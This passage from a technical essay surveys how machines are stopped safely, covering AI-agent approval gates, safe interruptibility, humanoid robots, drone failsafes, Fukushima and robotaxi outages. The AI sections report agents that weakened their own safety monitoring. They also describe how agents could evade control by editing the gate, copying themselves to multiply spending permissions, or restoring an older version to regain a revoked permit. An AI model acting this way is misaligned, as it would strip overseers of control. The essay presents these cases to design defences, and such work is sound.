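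A stop therefore raises the question of who may cancel the hotel if the agent's permit has expired. Under Tallam's rule, a policy that authorizes an action also authorizes its later compensation. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires a separate authorization instead. Tallam's rule makes cleanup faster, but it could leave a misbehaving agent with a working refund tool. Separate authorization avoids that, but a half-finished change could stay in place overnight if nobody is available to approve the repair. A reasonable compromise is to let the gate carry out the compensation, using steps that a developer wrote in advance and only for the affected booking.

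### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

A gate can't restrain an agent that can edit it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring around them, ABC News reported. The gate's program, clock, list of cancelled runs and means of recording approvals must therefore all be kept where the agent can't write to them. SoundGate, for example, accepts a decision only with a code calculated from a secret key, so an agent without the key can't approve its own request.

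Agents that rewrite their own software need further precautions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent with permission to spend 100 units of money that creates two modified copies of itself. If each copy inherits the permission, together they can spend 200. An agent could also restore an earlier version of itself and, with it, a permit that an operator had revoked. Zhu and Wang record permissions in a ledger outside the agent, which divides the 100 units between the copies. A restored version counts as a new agent and doesn't get its old authority back. A gate, also outside the agent, checks the ledger each time the agent acts.

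OpenAI uses an outside control of this kind on its own research computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, gives 35 seconds as the time between a halt order and the end of a job's model output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this, which also stops the output if it goes down. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software that runs the models checks a job's permission whenever the job requests more output. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to reduce, arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of asking afresh each time, so a stored permission acts as a very short permit. The halt applies to the model's output, so a script that the model had already started would have to be stopped separately.

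### Interruptions and learning

A gate stops an agent regardless of what the agent has learned, but frequent stops might change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions work best. The paper asks which learning rules become biased when an agent is interrupted. It defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, the agent eventually behaves as it would if it expected no further interruptions.

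In one example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching is worth more. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. The designers want it to keep going outside whenever fetching boxes is the better job, but it may learn to stay indoors because trips outside often end early.

Two standard learning rules differ on this point. Both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

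- **Sarsa** uses the next action the agent actually takes, including one that an interruption forces on it.
- **Q-learning** uses the best next action available, whether or not the agent takes it.

Suppose fetching a box once outside is worth 10, coming back in is worth 2, and sorting indoors is worth 6. The trip out earns nothing by itself, the discount is 0.9, and half the time a person interrupts and sends the robot back in. Under Sarsa, going outside is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.4, so the robot stays indoors. Under Q-learning, it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot goes out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa can be made safely interruptible with a small change to its update rule, which then uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

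The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, an agent that keeps exploring, and interruptions that leave it enough chances to explore. It covers what the agent learns in the long run, not how it behaves along the way. Today's language models fall outside these conditions because developers generally train them with other learning rules, and a deployed model usually doesn't update itself after each interruption. However, a deployed model can read that somebody plans to shut it down and take this into account in its next action, which the theorem doesn't address. Safe interruptibility also doesn't require an agent to keep its off switch working.

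Even an agent with no tendency to resist a stop needs a mechanism to enforce it. Khan observes that such an agent can still send an email during an approval pause if its framework allows parallel actions to run.

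## Machines that need power and control to stay safe

Most of the machines described so far are safe once they stop, and stay safe without power or software. Engineers call such a safe state fail-passive. Some machines don't have one: a walking robot collapses without power, and a drone falls. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat for days after its operators shut it down, so it overheats if its cooling stops.

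These machines need an active safe state, which is a stable condition that a working control system has to maintain. For a humanoid robot, this means standing still and balanced, and for a reactor, it means being shut down with coolant flowing. An active safe state can fail while the machine is in it. A standing robot may fall over if its computer crashes, whereas a stopped conveyor stays stopped. An active safe state can also be temporary. For example, a drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts.

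### A humanoid that has to keep its balance

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a safety system around a humanoid robot to find out which parts of it can be certified under existing standards. The robot, a Unitree G1 EDU, carried a one-inch cube between two stations beside a conveyor in a 3-by-1.5-meter space. The conveyor closed off most of the space, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

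Outside the robot, the stop chain consists of certified parts, ending with a safety controller that sends the stop order by radio. Software on the robot's computer receives the order and commands the walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. No contactors cut the power. The robot stays at a standstill until an operator acknowledges the stop.

Certification ends at that handover. The receiving software is a standard industrial control program, but it runs on an ordinary Linux computer with no safety rating. The walking controller is proprietary, and nobody has established how often it fails dangerously or what share of its faults it detects. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap and claim no performance level for the complete robot. They tentatively compare the stop to category 1, but it also resembles category 2, which the rules don't allow for an emergency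 stop, because the robot needs its motors on to stay upright.

For a conveyor, a faster stop is almost always safer. A walking robot that stops too abruptly can lose its balance, so the stop itself can injure someone. The result also depends on the robot's feet. With both on the ground, it has a wide base and can slow down quickly. If the order arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot can't simply freeze. It first has to put that foot down at the capture point, the place where a step will bring it to rest. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, the capture point is ahead of the robot's center of mass by a distance of

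x = v√(h/g)

where v is the robot's speed, h is the height of its center of mass and g is 9.8 meters per second squared. For a robot with its center of mass 0.7 meters up, walking at 0.5 meters per second, the distance is 13 centimeters. If a shove raises its speed to 2 meters per second, the distance becomes 53 centimeters. The leg may not reach that far in time, and the robot then needs several steps to recover, or falls.

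The stopping time therefore depends on when the stop order arrives. The light curtain must be far enough away to allow for the slowest case, when the robot has a foot in the air.

### What twelve trials can show

The team also tested whether the robot stops safely when it loses contact with the safety controller. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired link to the network, and stopping the safety controller itself. Each time, the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

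The trials are good evidence that a walking robot can respond to silence by standing still, but weak evidence about how often it would fall. A robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still complete 12 stops without falling 28 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 12 successes rule out only failure rates above about 22 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 stops without a fall.

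Machinery standards require far more than that. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the robot had to stop once an hour, proving that level by trials alone would take about three million stops without a fall. The usual alternative, the parts calculation described earlier, needs failure rates that nobody has for the walking controller.

The 12 trials also cover only one kind of event, because all four methods simply stop messages from reaching the robot. The walking controller was working each time, so the trials don't test what happens if it crashes, loses a sensor or meets a disturbance it can't correct. Ding and colleagues don't break the results down by foot position. They planned 20 to 30 trials for each of eight scenarios, including a person crossing the light curtain while the robot walks or picks up the cube, but left most of the reliability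 results to later work.

In the meantime, they suggest limiting the robot to walking speeds at which it can recover its balance, and treating any fault in the walking controller as a possible fall. Treating faults this way requires physical protection, such as keeping people farther away than the robot's height.

No published safety standard covers these robots yet. According to the proposal for a new one on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. The main industrial robot standard doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and a third standard, which includes mobile robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots with legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, but not robots in homes or public places. ISO listed it in mid-2026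 as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage with at least one more vote to come. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's German project entry, *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

### A simple controller in reserve

If nobody can certify a machine's main controller, a simpler one can stand by to take over. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace this idea to the Simplex architecture, which researchers proposed in 1998. Aviation engineers call it run-time assurance, and the standard ASTM F3269 describes how to apply it to aircraft. The design has four main parts:

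- **The complex function** does the normal work. It can be an AI model or any other software too complicated to certify.
- **The safety monitor** checks the aircraft's behavior, the complex function's output, or both.
- **The switch** transfers control when the monitor orders it.
- **The recovery function** is a simple, well-tested controller that keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

Under the published standard, ASTM (2021), the monitor disengages the complex function if it is working incorrectly or driving the aircraft toward an unsafe state. The recovery function can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. One of the standard's worked examples is a ground collision avoidance system, which may only be able to level the wings and climb, but that is enough to keep the aircraft from hitting a hillside. Another example involves a machine-learning autopilot.

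In this arrangement, if the complex function does a job that would normally require the highest level of assurance, the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet that level instead. Ancel et al. (2022), in a NASA paper on small drones, add that the monitor must be independent of the system it checks, simpler, and less likely to fail.

These parts also need reliable data. If an AI pilot and its monitor both use the same faulty altitude reading, the monitor will allow a descent into the ground. The standard therefore includes an input manager, which checks data from uncertified sources before the monitor or the recovery function uses it.

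Nagarajan and colleagues also explain how to find gaps in the protection. The aircraft's monitor must be able to detect misbehavior, and its recovery function must work, at every speed, height and other condition in which the complex function may operate. If an AI pilot can fly a drone at 20 meters per second but the recovery function is reliable only up to 15, the designer has to build a better recovery function or limit the AI to 15.

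The gate in the language-model drone study has a monitor but mostly lacks a recovery function, and Ramos Silva and Burke point out that it usually just rejects the command. In the Siemens robot, the walking controller is the part that most needs a backup, but it is also the only part that can bring the robot to a safe standstill.

### The last moment to switch

The recovery function has to take over while it can still succeed. A state is recoverable if the recovery function, starting from that state, can bring the machine to safety. For a moving machine, the state includes its speed as well as its position. If R is the set of all recoverable states, the AI may stay in control only while

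Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R

Here x is the current state and Δ is the longest time before the recovery function could take over, including the wait for the monitor's next check. Reach(x, Δ) contains every state the AI could put the machine in during that time. All of these states must be recoverable, because the AI could move the machine from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the switch.

A cart driving toward a wall is a simple example. Its speed is v, its distance from the wall is d, and its brakes slow it by b meters per second every second. Braking takes a distance of v²/2b, so a state is recoverable if d is at least that large. During the delay Δ, the AI could also accelerate toward the wall at a rate a. The AI can therefore keep control only while

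d ≥ vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/2b

The first two terms add up to the distance the cart could cover before the brakes engage, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed it could reach by then. The table assumes a delay of 0.1 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 1 meter per second squared.

| Speed | Braking rate | Braking distance alone | Distance at which the monitor has to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
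| 1.5 m/s | 3 m/s² (dry floor) | 38 cm | 58 cm |
| 3 m/s | 3 m/s² (dry floor) | 150 cm | 191 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² (wet floor) | 75 cm | 101 cm |

If the designer assumes a dry floor and somebody has just mopped it, the monitor switches at 58 centimeters when the cart needs 101. In the worst case, the cart hits the wall at about 1.1 meters per second. Always assuming a wet floor avoids this, but then the recovery function takes over more often than necessary, which is another kind of nuisance trip.

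Returning control to the AI needs a larger margin than taking it away. Otherwise the AI could accelerate as soon as the cart was back in a recoverable state, the monitor would brake again, and the two controllers would alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. The designer could require a clear meter and a half, or an operator's approval, before the AI resumes control.

One line of algebra describes the cart's recoverable states, but a humanoid's depend on the position and speed of every joint and on where its feet can go next. Several members of the Siemens team also worked on a neural network that estimates whether the robot can still reach a balanced stop, and starts the fallback before that becomes impossible. Ding and colleagues expect such a monitor to reduce the risk of falls. However, it gives a probability instead of a guarantee, so it doesn't provide the failure rate that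 certification requires.

### What a drone does when it loses its link

PX4 and ArduPilot, the autopilots in the drone study, let operators choose in advance what a drone does if it loses contact with the ground. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks the actions by severity. They include holding position, returning, landing, stopping the motors, and flight termination, which turns off all the flight controllers and can release a parachute. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* describes similar options for multicopters (drones with several rotors), but not flight termination. Operators can also let the drone continue a planned mission.

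Each of the four main actions is right in some places and dangerous in others:

| Action | A situation it suits | A situation where it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A brief radio dropout in open air | The ground station has failed for good, and the drone hovers until it has too little charge to get home |
| Return | A flight over open country with plenty of battery | The drone is inspecting the underside of a bridge, and climbs into the deck on its way to its return height |
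| Land | A flight over an empty field | The drone is over a lake or a busy road |
| Terminate | A drone with a parachute is about to enter an airport's airspace | The drone has no parachute and is above a crowd |

A drone that stops its motors 50 meters up hits the ground after about three seconds, at more than 100 kilometers per hour ignoring air resistance. PX4 therefore disables termination by default as a response to leaving the permitted area. An operator who selects that response has to change a second setting before it works.

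If two failures occur at once, PX4 takes the more severe of the two actions, which isn't always the safer one. Suppose a drone is set to return if it loses its remote control and to land if it loses its data link. If it loses both above a lake, it lands in the water, although returning would have saved it. An operator who plans to cross the lake should choose "return" for both.

Holding position can use up the battery charge that the drone needs to fly home. PX4 has an optional safeguard that sends the drone back when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed for the return. However, if the operator hasn't entered the battery's capacity and the battery doesn't report its remaining time, the safeguard never acts and gives no warning. The drone then has only the ordinary low-battery limits, which don't depend on its distance from home.

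The choice of timeout matters as much as the choice of action. By default, ArduPilot's multicopters respond after five seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual from the drone maker DeltaQuad, gives a default of 60 seconds before the drone returns. At 15 meters per second, a drone covers 75 meters in five seconds and 900 meters in 60. If a PX4 drone loses the control signal while a person is steering it by hand, it keeps flying with the last known stick position until the timeout ends. Most PX4 failsafes then hold the drone in place for a set time before the chosen action, so that the pilot can take over.

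Some failsafe actions also depend on equipment that may have failed. Returning home requires the positions of the drone and its home point. If PX4 loses the drone's position on an autonomous flight, it tries to land instead, and if it has no position estimate at all, it simply descends. ArduPilot's multicopters also land if they can't return because satellite positioning is unusable. When the link comes back, they stay in the failsafe mode until the pilot selects another, much as an emergency stop stays latched until someone resets it. ArduPilot's link-loss failsafe stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected, so the operator should confirm the connection before takeoff.

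A limit on where the drone may fly needs the same margin as the cart's wall. A development version of PX4 adds an inner boundary where the drone can hold before it reaches the outer one. For multicopters, the manual recommends a gap of at least v²/2a, where v is the drone's speed and a is the rate at which it can slow down. A drone flying at 12 meters per second that slows by 3 meters per second every second needs 24 meters, plus an allowance for wind and delays. A fixed-wing plane can't hover, so its gap has to be at least the radius of the circle it flies while waiting.

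Other vehicles need different actions. ArduPilot's *Rover Failsafes*, for ground vehicles, lists staying in place as an option, which needs no balancing and very little power. For underwater vehicles, ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists stopping the motors, holding depth or surfacing. Surfacing makes recovery easier, unless there is ice or a ship overhead.

### Fukushima Unit 1

A fail-safe response to one danger can make another worse. This happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan on March 11, 2011, when a fail-safe circuit closed valves in the Unit 1 reactor's emergency cooling system.

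The system, called an isolation condenser, needs no pumps. Steam from the reactor flows through pipes in a tank of water, condenses, and runs back into the reactor. The tank holds enough water for about six hours. Unit 1 had two of these condensers, A and B, with four valves each. Two of each condenser's valves were inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and had motors that ran on alternating current (AC). The other two were outside and ran on direct current (DC), which batteries could supply.

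A broken condenser pipe could release radioactive steam, so a detection circuit compared the pressure on the two sides of a bend in each pipe. If it detected a break, it switched off its own current, which caused motors to close every open valve. A failure of the circuit's power supply had the same effect. But the motors needed their own power for the 20 to 30 seconds it took to close a valve, so a valve could stop partway if that power failed.

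*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government investigation committee's interim report, reconstructs what happened. Both condensers started automatically about six minutes after the earthquake. The operators soon stopped them, then used only condenser A, turning it on and off with a single valve, 3A. Reactor pressure had just begun to rise when the tsunami knocked out the power at about 15:37, so the committee infers that the operators had closed 3A shortly before. The detection circuit then lost power and signalled the remaining valves to close, although the committee found no sign of a broken pipe.

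Investigators disagree about how many valves closed. The Japanese parliament's commission doubted that the fail-safe logic had worked as designed. It argued that AC power could not have outlasted DC power, because AC power could recharge the DC batteries. The Nuclear Regulation Authority inspected the site and rejected this argument in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014). The detection circuit's distribution board was in a flooded basement, while the board for the circuit that passed on its order was on a dry floor, so one circuit could fail before the other.

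The regulator concluded that valves 2A and 2B, both outside the containment, had closed because the detection circuit lost power. It found that two of the inner valves on condenser B had probably stayed open, but it could not determine the position of those on condenser A. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the isolation valves had almost completely closed, and that the condenser did not work from then on.

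The control room had lost its lights and instruments. The operators couldn't remember whether they had left valve 3A open or closed, and nobody realized that a power failure would close the other valves. None of them had operated the condenser before that day. A water gauge briefly worked again and showed the level in the reactor falling by 60 centimeters in 14 minutes. Engineers at the site's emergency center calculated that the top of the fuel would be exposed within about an hour, but didn't conclude that the condenser had stopped.

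At 18:18 some indicator lamps came back on and showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. The operators now suspected the fail-safe logic and opened both, but saw only a little steam. Seven minutes later they closed 3A again, fearing that the tank was short of water and that the pipes might break. The emergency center didn't learn of this and still believed that the condenser was working. The operators reopened the valve at about 21:30, again with little effect. An explosion destroyed the upper part of the reactor building the next afternoon.

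According to the government committee, Unit 1 lost almost all its cooling soon after the tsunami, and the later valve operations made very little difference. Condenser A's tank was still about 65 percent full seven months later, so it had boiled off little water. The committee attributed this to the inner valves being barely open. The parliamentary commission instead attributed it to hydrogen from the overheated fuel blocking the condenser's tubes.

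The fail-safe logic was only part of the cause. If the operators had closed 3A, condenser A was already off when the power failed, and they couldn't reopen 3A from the control room. The logic then closed a second valve in the same pipe loop, and perhaps others that nobody could reach while the reactor was hot. Without that logic, opening 3A at 18:18 might have restored the cooling, although the fuel may already have been damaged by then.

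Valves that stay in position when their control power fails would have avoided the unwanted closure, but they would also leave a broken pipe open if the break and the power failure happened together. A better circuit would distinguish a detected break from a loss of power, for example by requiring a positive signal from a second, separately powered sensor before closing the valves. The operators would still have needed a valve-position display with its own battery and a way to open valve 3A without the plant's power.

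## Road vehicles that stop in traffic

A driverless car can almost always stop, and it needs no power or software to stay stopped. But the traffic around it keeps moving, so a car that stops in a lane can cause a crash behind it or block an ambulance.

### Minimal risk conditions

SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the usual terms for automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. A minimal risk maneuver is the driving that brings the car to that state.

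A minimal risk condition is one with the lowest risk available at the time, which may still be too high. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that it is therefore not always a safe state. They also argue that a car that brakes without assessing its surroundings isn't performing a minimal risk maneuver, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe.

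The term "minimal risk manoeuvre" may change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a UN draft from May 2026 replaces it in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker commitment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026.

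A car can end or continue a trip in several ways after a fault. Each option in the table requires everything the options above it require, plus something more.

| Option | What else has to work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | Brakes | The car leaves its lane on a bend, or the vehicle behind hits it |
| Stop in the lane | Steering and lane detection | Traffic hits the stopped car or can't get past |
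| Stop on the shoulder | Sensors covering the side and rear, and a free shoulder | The car hits someone while changing lanes |
| Leave the road | A map, the car's position, and several more minutes of reliable driving | The fault gets worse on the way |
| Finish the trip | Nearly everything that normal driving needs | Passengers stay in a faulty car for longer |

The simplest ways of stopping work after the widest range of faults, but they leave the car in the worst places. J3016 gives stopping in the lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

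Suppose a car at 50 kilometers per hour brakes suddenly, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. To avoid a crash, the second car needs a gap of at least the distance it travels before braking, about 21 meters. Many drivers follow only one second behind, a gap of about 14 meters. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated this situation on a city street and judged straight-line braking an unsafe response to a lost connection, even at the braking rates human drivers use.

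### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It also reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which left cars waiting in the road for answers.

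The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data for the state regulator show 1,593 stoppages. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) says they each lasted two minutes or more. Waymo said that just over 800 cars entered the blackout area, so many of them must have stopped more than once, although some accounts treat 1,593 as the number of stopped cars.

A confirmation works like a permit for a single action. The car may not cross until a person approves, and if nobody answers, it stays where it is. This rule is cautious when one car needs approval, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need it at the same time for the same reason.

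Waymo had about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. It hasn't published how often the cars asked for help or how long each answer took, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars each drive for ten minutes between requests, and the operators can answer 35 requests a minute. If no car had to wait, the cars would send 80 requests a minute. The queue grows until only 350 cars are moving and sending 35 requests a minute, which the operators can keep up with. The other 450 are stopped in the road, and each waits about 13 minutes for an answer.

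The queue is sensitive to both the request rate and the number of operators. If the cars send requests half as often, 700 keep moving and the wait falls to about three minutes. Doubling the number of operators also keeps 700 moving and cuts the wait to about a minute and a half. A company that staffs for ordinary demand can therefore have far too few operators in a blackout.

The backlog also affected city emergency staff trying to clear the streets. They called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. In January, Waymo had told the state regulator only that there were a "small number of instances", according to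 Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Workers had to retrieve just over 60 cars by hand. Waymo counted two cars that first responders had moved, but the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that first responders had become "default roadside assistance".

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo paused the service during the blackout, commanded its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then updated the whole fleet to receive information about regional power cuts and cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by urgency.

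If the cars ask for human approval less often, the queue gets shorter, but fewer crossings get a human check. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution when the service was new. Judging whether the cars now cross dark intersections safely enough without the checks requires their record there, and Waymo has not said how many of the 7,000 crossings needed human approval.

City supervisors were unconvinced. Waymo would not say how many operators it had added or how long its cars had blocked traffic, and it would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices. A state law, AB 1777, required companies, by July 2026, to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds.

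Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also criticizes the cars' design. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. J3016 distinguishes Level 3 cars, in which a person must be ready to take over, from Level 4 cars, which must handle their own failures. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, and waits there for help, arguably belongs in Level 3.

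Smith also noticed in images of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive might approve one from a car that can't move because another robotaxi is in front of it. Clearing the jam requires software that treats the cars as a group and frees the front one first. He adds that if the blackout had also cut off wireless communication, no number of operators could have helped.

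### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Police in Wuhan, in central China, began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis had stopped in the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu.

The official police statement confirmed that numerous cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move, that nobody was hurt, and that the likely cause was a "system failure". Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a news video, and the reports that passengers were trapped for nearly two hours to local media.

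One of those passengers told Wang (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026) that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road and that nobody at customer service answered. After about 30 minutes, the car played a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

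Most accounts point to lost communication as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. A commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the lost connection triggered each car's minimal risk strategy, but gives no source.

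The city's transport bureau promised on April 2 to publish its findings. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, and mentioned no official finding. The network explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

If the cars stopped because they lost their link, they behaved like a machine whose watchdog stops it when heartbeat signals cease. But a car that has lost its link may still have working cameras, steering and brakes, so it might be able to drive itself to the roadside. The passenger on the ring road said that his car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency call system responded. The car could evidently still drive by then, but his account doesn't establish whether it needed outside help to do so.

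### How regulators in China responded

Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. In April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licenses for driverless cars, so companies could not expand their fleets or enter new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its story in The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) adds that local governments had to strengthen their safety reviews.

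In August, passengers in some outer districts of Wuhan could order the cars again. FintecDaily reports that the service was still patchy and excluded the busy city center. On August 18, Apollo Go updated its user terms, which list network failures and lost communication among the risks passengers accept by booking.

A new national standard, GB 44721-2026, specifies where a car should stop. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, said in an interview with 唐 (2026), *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that a Level 3 car should aim to stop at the roadside, out of the way of traffic. A Level 4 car has the stricter goal of reaching a safe area. 数智研究社 reports that the final draft also required cars to use their onboard systems to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance.

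Under these rules, a vehicle that loses its link would not be meant to stop in a live lane. The industry ministry began work on the standard in 2025, according to 法治日报's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), so the standard wasn't simply a reaction to Wuhan. The ministry plans to apply it from July 1, 2027.

### Cruise and the opposite error

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 meters at up to 12 kilometers per hour.

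Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the lane after that kind of collision. One camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her.

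Pulling over was much worse than staying in the lane here, though it is often better, because the car's software had misidentified what the car hit. A human driver who felt such an impact would probably have stayed still and got out to look. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging.

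*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a review of public incidents, lists this case alongside cars that stopped in the wrong place. In one entry, about ten robotaxis stopped together in narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and could not move. In another, cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In 2026, a car in Austin obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

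The table is titled as a list of stopping incidents, but four of its eleven entries describe cars that moved when they should have stayed still. These include the dragging, a car that drove away from police officers, and cars that drove through emergency scenes. Tandon and colleagues propose that cars learn to recognize people with authority, follow gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from a remote operator. A police officer could then direct a stopped car out of an ambulance's way.

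The incidents come from news reports, hearings and court papers, which rarely record stops that went well. They show that stopping can cause harm, but not how often it does so compared with how often it prevents a crash. Relying on people to guide the cars also has limits. Remote operators were the bottleneck in San Francisco, and a car that follows gestures could obey the wrong person.

### Starting again after a stop

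Most rules cover how a car reaches a minimal risk condition but barely cover how it leaves one. The EU requires the car's self-checks, a human operator or both to confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and requires human interaction every time, much like the reset after an emergency stop. If an outage stops a hundred cars, this requirement creates a second queue for the operators, even after the original fault is fixed.

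*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists almost 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver and sorts them into faults, conditions the car was not designed for, and events that nobody planned for. The reason matters because a car that stopped for heavy rain can continue when the rain ends, while one with a broken sensor may need a tow truck.

The operator has to choose whether to leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or move it slowly to a better place, which Kröger and Brettin call "limping".

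| Where the car has stopped | Reason to move it | Reason to leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Highway lane | Fast traffic may hit it | It may swerve into another lane, or lose its link halfway |
| Highway shoulder | Even the shoulder may be too dangerous | It would have to merge into fast traffic from a standstill |
| Lane on a city or country road | It is in the way, although traffic is slower | The fault may make moving more dangerous than waiting |
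| Side of a city or country road | The cause has gone and the trip can continue | There is usually time to send somebody |

Other drivers add a further risk. Once they have grown used to a stationary car, they may not expect it to pull out.

The operator must make this choice with information that comes mainly from the car, which may itself have failed. National rules also differ on what the operator may do. In Germany, an operator can suggest a maneuver, but the car can reject it. In Switzerland, if the car can't move by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it. According to Smith, a car might reject everything a remote operator suggests, which would leave it stuck even with a perfect connection.

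Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the reasons in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, asking a series of yes-or-no questions about what might happen next. In most cases the car could stop safely, but many of the sequences of events ended with the car returning to the road for a while, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The method is good at revealing gaps in the rules but gives no probabilities. The study covers only privately owned cars. For fleets, Kröger and Brettin warn that a shoulder may not have room for several stopped cars.

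They draw the stricter conclusion that a car should perhaps not use a road where even its best available stop would be unacceptably dangerous, even if it can drive there well. A long tunnel without a shoulder might be such a road.

### Remote driving only where the car can stop alone

Remote operators can also steer a car themselves, for example through roadworks that its software can't handle. Brettin and colleagues explain that if the connection fails halfway through, the automated system has to perform the minimal risk maneuver in conditions it wasn't designed for. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

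Companies usually choose where to allow remote driving by measuring the mobile network. A good network makes a failure less likely but can't rule one out, because the company doesn't control the masts or how many other people are using them. Brettin and colleagues propose a different test:

remote driving is allowed in conditions c only if c ∈ M

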